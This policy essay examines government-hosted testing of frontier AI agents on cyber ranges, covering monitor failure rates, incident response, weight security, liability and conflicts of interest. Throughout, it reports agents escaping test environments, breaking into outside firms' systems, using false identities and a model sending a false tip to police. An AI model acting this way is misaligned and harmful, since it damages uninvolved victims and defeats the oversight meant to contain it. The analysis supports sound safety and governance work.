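In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reads the October practices as a warning against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. In the sentence he quotes, the agencies only ask operators to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before use. Other parts of the practices support his reading better. For example, the agencies want people to verify the key facts of an incident and models from another family to cross-check them. Experts told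 Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best.

Staff time limits how far operators can combine automated monitoring with human review. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 runs, and each false alarm takes half an hour to check, staff will spend 50 hours checking 100 false alarms. The operator should use automated rules to stop runs in obvious cases and leave the decisions that need judgement to staff.

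### How risk grows with the number of runs

Suppose each run independently has a probability p of including an unsanctioned action against an outsider. The chance that at least one of n runs includes such an action is then 1 − (1 − p)^n.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs in July, a rate of about 8.2%. At that rate, the chance of at least one such run in 50 would be 1 − 0.918^50, or about 99%. If a monitor stopped 95% of these runs in time, the chance of one getting through would fall to about 0.41% per run, but would still be about 19% over 50 runs.

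| Number of runs | No monitor | Monitor stops 95% in time | Monitor stops 99% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 99% | 19% | 4% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 87% | 34% |

The 95% and 99% are invented, but they show how hard the task is. To keep the chance of missing an unsanctioned run below 1% over 50 runs, a monitor would have to stop about 99.8% of unsanctioned runs in time. Lowering p by closing the outside connection would be easier than reaching that rate.

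Real runs aren't independent. AISI's agents reused one another's accounts, and a faulty prompt affected multiple runs at once. Such links tend to make incidents cluster. In the extreme case, where all 50 runs go right or wrong together, the chance of an incident is only 8%, but any incident involves all 50. A monitor's misses can cluster too. If it fails to recognise one method and the agents can share it, a 95% success rate on past runs offers little protection.

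AISI's rate doesn't apply to a closed platform either, because its July agents had open internet access. An agent without a connection would first have to get past a boundary, which should make actions against outsiders much rarer, though they can still happen, as they did in OpenAI's incident. An operator needs to estimate p from attempts and near-misses on its own platform, and should recalculate it for each new model because 9 of AISI's 10 runs came from Mythos 5.

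### One incident from shutdown to restart

The October practices cover most of what the operator should do if an agent attacking a simulated company network gets out through a shared service and logs in to a real firm's server.

Staff first have to decide how serious the event is. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Because implicit limits count, AISI's July case would qualify even though nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, such as an agent finding the flaw in the shared service just before staff closed it.

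The agencies want operators to set severity scores in advance, but leave developing them to future work. Until a common scale exists, a testing platform could give its highest score to any contact with an outsider's system, because the operator can't see from its own side how much damage the agent has done there.

The definition excludes actions caused by an adversarial prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in something the agent reads), which the agencies count as instructed. This distinction makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but the firm whose server the agent entered suffers the same harm, so the operator should respond in the same way whether or not an injection caused the action.

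Next, the platform automatically shuts down the affected run and pauses similar agents. If the operator has ten attempts running at once, it should pause the other nine, as they may have found the same route. Staff then revoke the credentials the agent obtained, but they can revoke only those they control. The firm has to change its own passwords, so the operator needs to notify it within hours.

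Operators usually destroy machines after each attempt, but at this point those machines hold the evidence, so the platform should freeze them and cut their connections instead. The agencies also want operators to preserve network logs, rejected actions, reasoning and the model's weights as far as the investigation needs them. A government operator that reaches a closed model over a network can't save the weights, so its contract should require the developer to keep that exact version.

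Participants at a NIST workshop pointed to a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk. On a platform that tests copies of hospital networks, the operator should keep these records under separate access rules and should not delete them early.

Before restarting, the operator rebuilds the platform from verified versions and fixes or reports every flaw the agent used. It then confirms that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work, and checks that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Finally, it documents its decision and the remaining risk it is accepting. A developer whose model misbehaved during training also has to avoid a recovery that rewards the behaviour or makes it harder to detect later.

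A replay tests only the route the agent took last time. In July, OpenAI's agents were online again a day after the company repaired its package service and resumed testing. The operator should therefore also let capable agents attack the repaired platform while it is isolated. Customers also need more than a contractor's assurance. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that the issues were no longer active and that it had added safeguards. A customer given such an assurance should ask to see the checks reject a deliberately misconfigured environment.

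Well before tests restart, the operator tells the affected firm what happened and shares timelines and transcripts with the firm's responders. It also tells anyone whose systems the agent used to reach that firm. It makes the reports the law requires, which in the United States may go to CISA and law enforcement. It can then send CAISI and the NSA a voluntary account of what the agent did and why. The operator publishes a report when the law requires it or when publishing would no longer help an attacker.

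### Late notice to the people affected

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* complained in August that operators had taken at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to detect the behaviour. By the operators' own accounts, AISI took three days and OpenAI ten, while Anthropic's fourth case, from January, went undetected for roughly half a year or more.

The Mitiga co-founder also says that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. These figures measure different things, as a developer can't notify anyone of an incident it hasn't found, but the effect on a victim is similar. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim that hears on day 84 has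 six days left to save the evidence, and one that hears after four months may find it already gone.

The same article criticises the October practices for addressing the organisations that run agents, when none of the victims was running one. That is a little unfair, because the practices ask those organisations to notify victims and to open a channel through which victims can report to them. Their weak point is that they are voluntary, so a victim can't compel an operator to follow them. NIST plans to update its general guidance on incidents and convene a group on monitoring and containing agents, but MeriTalk reports that NIST's road map sets no deadlines.

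Victims also have little chance of getting an independent account of what happened. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. According to The Decoder, METR's own investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved.

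A lawsuit over the attack could force some disclosure. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious.

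A public host could do better without waiting for a law by promising to contact victims within 24 hours of identifying them, even before the investigation is complete, and to keep its own logs for at least a year.

### AISI's pause and return

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended AISI after the July incident, telling The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly." AISI did stop it within an hour of the alert, but had failed to catch it during the previous three days. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments.

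In July, only the general security monitoring at the AI Security Institute (AISI) detected anything, so the real-time monitoring addresses the most obvious failure. On 1 October, about two months after disclosing the incident, AISI announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most evaluation activity. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes with support from the NCSC, and had also changed how AISI makes decisions about risk during evaluations. AISI described this as the first phase of continuing work.

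AISI was right to pause testing, because it had learned that it couldn't see what its agents were doing. But the pause lasted two months and new models appear every few weeks, so it probably delayed some findings. A second institute with a similar range could have continued some of the work.

AISI set its own conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them. The NCSC's support makes that decision more credible, but both bodies belong to the same government. AISI could make its next restart easier to judge by publishing a target for how fast its monitor must raise an alarm, as OpenAI has done, and the results of tests against that target.

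### Who stops a test and who restarts it

Many people should be able to stop a run without asking anyone, including whoever is on duty, the host's security team and the developer. The monitor should also be able to stop a run by itself when an agent crosses a fixed boundary. None of them should need proof of harm, because the evidence may take days to collect and the agent can do a lot in that time.

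Very few people should be able to restart testing after an incident. They need the results of the investigation, evidence that the repaired containment works, and the authority to accept the remaining risk. Under the October practices, an organisation's leadership makes this decision and should start or resume testing only when satisfied with the risk. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in pausing projects. That makes sense for suspending a whole programme of tests, but staff should be able to stop a single run without waiting for an executive.

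There are good reasons to have different people decide when to stop a test and when to restart it. Evaluators want their results and may have only 30 days with a model, so they have a motive to restart too soon. They may also hesitate to stop a run if they expect to have to justify a long closure. If someone else decides about the restart, a duty officer can stop a run immediately, even at night, and leave any debate about it until later.

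On a government platform, the operator's duty staff would stop a run. After an incident, a senior official of the host would approve the restart, and a security specialist who hadn't designed the test should also have to agree. The developer could refuse to let its model take part again, but it shouldn't be able to order a restart. For an ordinary false alarm, a duty manager from outside the evaluation team could let the run continue and record why.

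In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Another bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported in September that none of the House proposals appeared close to becoming law. A shutdown order would probably come too late to protect the victim of a single test run, but it could stop an operator that kept testing after repeated incidents.

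## What a government takes on by hosting the platform

A government that hosts the platform must stop and restart tests safely, protect companies' models and answer to anyone an agent harms. The public may also trust a model more because the government has tested it. A government that leaves testing to developers avoids most of these burdens but knows less about the models.

### What a thief could take

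Unreleased models, unpatched flaws, working attack code and secret tests could all accumulate on one platform. A foreign intelligence service would otherwise have to break into several companies to get the same material.

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. A stolen flaw loses most of its value once users install a patch. A government can replace a stolen test, although AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. But nobody can take back stolen model weights, and the thief can run the model indefinitely without anyone watching. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers frequently give the American centre versions with reduced guardrails. If a tester held the weights of such a version, a thief who stole them would have fewer safeguards to remove.

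A theft would also undermine earlier test results. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can judge the risk of misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators often have that advantage because they have special access, such as to a version of the model without safety training. Someone who steals the weights can get the same access.

Evidence on the likelihood of theft comes mostly from outside these platforms. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could steal weights from leading developers. Governments have lost comparable material too. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used one of them. This evidence doesn't establish a probability of theft, but the NSA leak shows that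 an intelligence agency's involvement doesn't guarantee security.

Developers take part voluntarily, so a leak could also leave the platform without models to test. Ball and Frazier warn that developers may stop cooperating if they conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

### Where to keep the weights

The government can take a full copy of the model's weights, but the simplest way to reduce the risk of theft is to leave them with the developer and have the platform query the model remotely. Another option is a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents the hardware protects even from the machine's owner. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and only the agreed output leaves the enclave.

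| Arrangement | Risk of theft | Secrecy of the test | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the weights; platform queries them remotely | No new copy to steal | Weak: the developer can read what the agent reads | Weakest: the developer can end the test or change the model |
| Weights in a sealed enclave | A new copy, which the hardware protects; a flaw in the hardware could expose it | Good if neither side can read the other's material | Good if the developer can't interrupt the run |
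| Copy on government machines | Highest: a complete new copy that administrators may be able to reach | Best: the developer need not see anything | Best: the government controls the run |

An enclave looks like the best compromise, but it isn't ready for every test. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. That is a problem for tests in which an agent may spend 15 hours attacking a network. Remote access is therefore still the sensible default, with a copy reserved for tests that the developer must not see.

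Keeping a copy of the model's weights on the platform also puts them close to an agent that is good at breaking into computers. The weights should be on a separate network with a strict limit on outgoing data. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model file would take more than 11 days to transfer, while a log of 100 million tokens, at about four bytes each, would take around seven minutes. The limit would hardly affect normal work and would give staff days to notice a theft over the network, though it wouldn't stop someone from taking a disk out of the building.

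In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights. Each is defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
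| SL5 | The top agencies' highest-priority operations |

An unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills would probably be a high priority for a foreign agency, so a government that stores its weights should aim for SL5. Little public evidence shows who meets which level. Barnett and Thiergart described developers' security in 2024 as far from robust against state attackers, which suggests they were below SL5 and perhaps below SL4. Their security may have improved since then, but attackers also have better tools now.

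A government can't assume its own machines are more secure. Before it accepts any model weights, it should have outsiders assess the exact system that will hold them, because a server can be insecure even if the agency's security is generally good. It should also delete its copy of the weights when the test ends, unless investigators need it.

### Insiders and contractors

Some people need access to the platform's secrets to work there, and people with legitimate access have taken government secrets before. Edward Snowden copied large numbers of NSA documents in 2013 while working for a contractor. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of giving the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks.

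An insider could also do harm without stealing anything. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to help with a cyberattack. The operator's logs might look normal, since evaluators routinely ask such models for attacks.

Besides temporary accounts and separation of duties, Charnock and colleagues recommend personnel screening and records of who opened which files. Visitors can read sensitive documents in a supervised room instead of receiving copies. A testing platform should add a rule that no single person can copy weights or start a model outside a scheduled test. These measures make a theft harder to carry out alone and easier to trace, but they wouldn't stop two people working together.

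Contractors need the same controls, though the host knows less about their staff and how they work. A contractor that serves several developers may also hold secrets from several of them. The host should limit each contractor to one part of the platform and reserve the right to inspect the contractor's own systems.

Staffing problems make all of this harder. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that cuts at US government agencies have eliminated decades of in-house expertise on cybersecurity threats and lowered morale. It adds that Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify where the staff and resources for testing will come from. If only a few people understand the platform, an operator may be tempted to give each of them access to everything.

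### Who is liable when an agent breaks in

Suppose an AI agent in a government test reaches the internet and breaks into a small software company's systems. The agent copies customer records, and the company spends £200,000 on repairs. Neither British nor American law makes clear who should pay or whether anyone has committed a crime.

#### What permission covers

A government can authorise an attack on its own range, and a hospital can authorise one on a copy of its network, but neither can authorise an attack on the software company. The developer's agreement to the test doesn't authorise one either, because the developer has no right to control access to that company's computers.

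An operator could face legal claims even if its agent never enters a computer unlawfully. According to Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, GitHub reportedly confirmed that the activity in AISI's July test violated its terms. The firm thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate legal claim when an agent breaks a website's rules. It lists the agent's use of false identities to deceive people as a separate legal issue.

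#### American law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information. It also covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that an operator could be reckless if it turns off a capable model's safeguards while leaving a connection to outside networks. But recklessness in that provision applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. An evaluator who meant to attack only a sealed range could argue that they never intended to access the software company's server. That defence would be weaker if the evaluator had given the agent open internet access and told it to attack.

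No court had decided such a case when Cohen and colleagues wrote in August. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of the creator of a program that spread across university, government and military computers. They also cite a 2021 case in which a car manufacturer's remote software update caused unintended damage. In both cases, however, people had deliberately sent software to other people's computers, which is closer to intentional access than a sandbox escape is.

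Section 4 of the executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally, according to the Federal Register. The section has no exception for testers, but the Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The NSA might rely on that exemption, but CAISSI is neither kind of agency. It is unclear whether an accidental break-in would count as authorised work.

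The victim may care more about compensation. The Act lets some victims sue, and Cohen and colleagues think such a suit could succeed against a company that tested recklessly. A victim suing the government would more likely use the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for negligence by federal employees if a private person would be liable in the same situation. That law doesn't cover negligence by independent contractors, injuries that occur abroad or decisions that involve policy judgement.

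Under the exception for policy judgement, the government might be immune if officials decided how much isolation to buy by weighing cost against risk. The government would find immunity harder to claim if staff started a run after a compulsory connection check had failed, because staff had no discretion to ignore the check. Strict internal rules could therefore make the government easier to sue, but a host shouldn't keep its rules vague to avoid this, because strict rules make tests safer.

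#### British law

Britain's main hacking law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access. The law firm thinks this may leave out operators who are merely negligent or reckless. Another section of the Act covers reckless damage, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. The staff in the software company example would probably have committed neither offence.

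The company could still sue. AISI is part of a government department, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for wrongs by its employees and agents much as a private employer would be. But the company would have to prove that AISI owed it a duty of care and had been negligent. English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and much of the £200,000 might fall into that category.

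Current proposals for reform mostly concern people who access systems deliberately and for good reasons. They could protect those people, but they wouldn't settle who pays when an agent strays. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the government wants to update the Computer Misuse Act, partly to help security professionals. In a February debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed a review of whether legitimate cyber researchers need a statutory defence. Computer Weekly quotes an argument for a public-interest defence that would let British defenders use AI tools with legal certainty.

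A bill on AISI's powers could settle this. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments related to statutory powers for the institute.

#### Sharing the cost

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. A government host makes many of those choices, including whether to remove safeguards and how to isolate the test, so it would be hard to justify passing all the blame to the developer.

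A lawyer quoted by ImmuniWeb, a security company, goes further, saying that existing law on both sides of the Atlantic probably makes the operator liable for damage after an escape. The statutes don't justify that much confidence. But as Mishcon de Reya points out, future operators will find it harder to claim they didn't know the risk, because the attack on Hugging Face has made it widely known.

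The host should record who approved each test, which safeguards were off and why the containment seemed adequate. Cohen and colleagues think such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether staff can reconstruct an agent's instructions, credentials and outside contacts from the records alone, and whether those records would still exist 90 days later.

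Good records help the host defend itself, but they do not compensate the software company. A government could promise to cover the reasonable costs of anyone its tests harm, without requiring them to prove negligence. Five cases at £200,000 each would cost £1 million, about 1.5% of AISI's annual budget. A rare large incident could cost far more, so the treasury would have to guarantee the payments.

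### An agency that wants to use the models it tests

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He explained that new models could do far more than earlier ones. He didn't say which companies the agency was talking to or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Access might mean using a company's service, running a model on government systems or receiving one for security tests.

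The NSA has uses for these models beyond testing them. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency was using versions of Mythos to test defences on US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a joint task force to get commercial models onto highly classified networks. A former deputy commander told Politico that such tools are becoming essential for offensive and defensive operations. The Council on Foreign Relations says the Pentagon is pursuing AI-augmented offensive cyber operations.

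This creates several conflicts of interest. The agency could set a low threshold to see more models early, or keep quiet about an ability it wants to use. It might also discourage safeguards that would hinder its own work. Developers could worry that refusing a military request would affect how officials treat their models in testing. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax some restrictions on military use. There is no public evidence that the NSA has distorted a test, but the tests are classified, so outsiders would be unlikely to know.

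Britain may have a milder version of the problem. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays an Axios report that British intelligence services had access to Mythos through AISI. A civilian institute doesn't remove the conflict if intelligence services can get access to the model through it.

#### Whether anyone else could do the work

There is a serious argument that the NSA's expertise is irreplaceable, because the agency knows how foreign states attack networks and which techniques they already have. Barnett and Thiergart note that outsiders can't easily judge how capable state attackers are, because that information is classified. Civilian evaluators might therefore miss an important ability or raise an alarm about one that hostile states have had for years.

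That is a good reason to involve the NSA, but a weaker one for letting it make the final decision. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted that technical expertise is concentrated in CAISI and other parts of NIST, and expected them to play a meaningful role in the reviews. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) called NIST's experts a trusted resource for leading AI developers and praised CAISI's public findings on Chinese models. Those findings show that civilian staff can do useful work and publish the results.

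The NSA could supply attack scenarios and verify results while a civilian body set the threshold and signed the verdict. The outside assessors proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would add another check. The host should also forbid the NSA from using a model supplied for testing in its operations. To use the model operationally, the agency should make a separate agreement with the developer, handled by different staff.

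Someone outside the agency has to verify these separations. An inspector general or a legislative committee could do it without publishing secrets. The October practices on control incidents also recommend independent external auditors, though mainly to check an organisation's controls and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Kosiba promised that humans would check the NSA's use of AI for compliance with surveillance law, which addresses privacy but not the agency's interest in the outcome of a test.

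Oversight takes time, and a strict separation could stop an operational team from warning evaluators about an urgent threat. The rule could allow such warnings while restricting what information leaves the tests. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center has a broader objection. He told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy, and that it neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A civilian decision-maker would be better placed to consider those risks.

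### When people read a test as approval

An AI company could truthfully say that the government tested its model before release, and many customers would take this to mean that the model is safe. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that critics expected the American tests to offer only performative reassurance. The order's design supports their concern, because a model that shows alarming cyber capabilities in the tests can still go on sale.

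A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as about 31%.

A failed test can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on that model. An official who had seen only its Zero Energy score might have thought it posed little danger to a real company.

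A test also provides little evidence about models that don't exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that weaker abilities will reliably appear early enough to serve as a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial progress on Zero Energy may have hinted at GPT-6 Astra's later success there, but anyone who looked only at completed attacks would have had no warning.

Even a very hard range tests only a narrow task. On Zero Energy, the goal was to recover the password hash of one administrator account, according to Help Net Security. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may matter more for criminal misuse. The test could also understate the threat to real networks. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

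An agent's ability and conduct also need separate tests. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that older testing methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. A network test that checks only for the final password has the same weakness, since an agent could get the password after attacking someone outside the test.

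The host can reduce false assurance by never saying that a model passed. It could instead publish a statement such as "This version completed the range in 4 of 10 attempts, with safeguards off and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. We did not test whether it helps human attackers." The statement should expire on a set date, or sooner if the developer substantially changes the model. The contract should forbid the developer from advertising the test without that statement.

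This won't stop every misunderstanding, and silence can mislead people too. If a government tests a model and publishes nothing, customers may assume that it found nothing wrong.

### The argument for a government host

The alternative is to let developers run the tests themselves or pay contractors to do it. The argument for a government host has five premises:

1. Governments need to know which models could help with serious attacks before those models spread.
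2. Developers and the contractors they pay have an interest in favourable results and lack some classified knowledge of real attacks.
3. A government platform would be more independent and could use that knowledge.
4. A government can contain the agents and protect the material at least as well as developers can.
5. The information is worth the cost and the added risk.

The need for early knowledge is the easiest premise to defend. Even if tests never prove a model safe, a government can act when they find a dangerous ability, without knowing everything else the model can do. It can warn hospitals and speed up patches, whether or not it has the power to delay the release.

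Developers accused of bias can reply that they know their models best and that some of them have published embarrassing failures. Those points deserve weight, but a government that relies on developers can't easily find what they missed. Even Microsoft, which regularly tests its own models, told Gold that the American centre adds technical, scientific and national-security expertise. Microsoft has an interest in good relations with the government, so its statement is only modest support.

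The White House's growing control over CAISSI is the best objection to the claim that public institutes are independent. A government can have political or military reasons to hide a result, just as a company can have commercial ones. But AISI's record shows that a public institute can publish unwelcome findings, including about itself. An institute's independence therefore depends on who controls it and whether it may publish, not on public ownership alone.

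The claim that a government would contain agents better than developers do is the weakest. AISI's agents acted against outsiders in the same month as OpenAI's, and nobody has shown that public operators are better at preventing this. Developers would also continue their own tests, so a government platform would add a second place from which an agent could escape. The best reply is that a government can run far fewer tests, choose only those that others can't do well, and isolate them more strictly than a developer in a hurry would. This is plausible, but the host would have to demonstrate it before testing each new generation of models.

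Whether the benefits are worth the risks depends heavily on the platform's design. A platform that queries models remotely adds little risk of losing weights, while a national store of weights, flaws and attack code would add a lot. A victim may also find it easier to sue a company than a state with partial immunity, an advantage of private hosting that its supporters could emphasize more. The government could remove much of that advantage by promising to compensate victims.

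A law could strengthen the alternative by requiring developers to hire licensed auditors, report incidents and pay for any harm. Taxpayers would spend less, and the government wouldn't create a new target for thieves. But officials would still need enough skill to tell a good audit from a bad one, and that skill is hard to keep without running tests. Auditors without security clearances also couldn't use classified attack methods.

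The argument therefore supports a small government platform that leaves the weights with developers where possible and concentrates on classified or disputed questions. It gives little support to collecting every new model in one government facility. It is also much weaker for a government that won't let its testers publish or won't keep them separate from people who want to use the models, because that government would take on the risks of hosting for testing that is little more independent than the developers' own.
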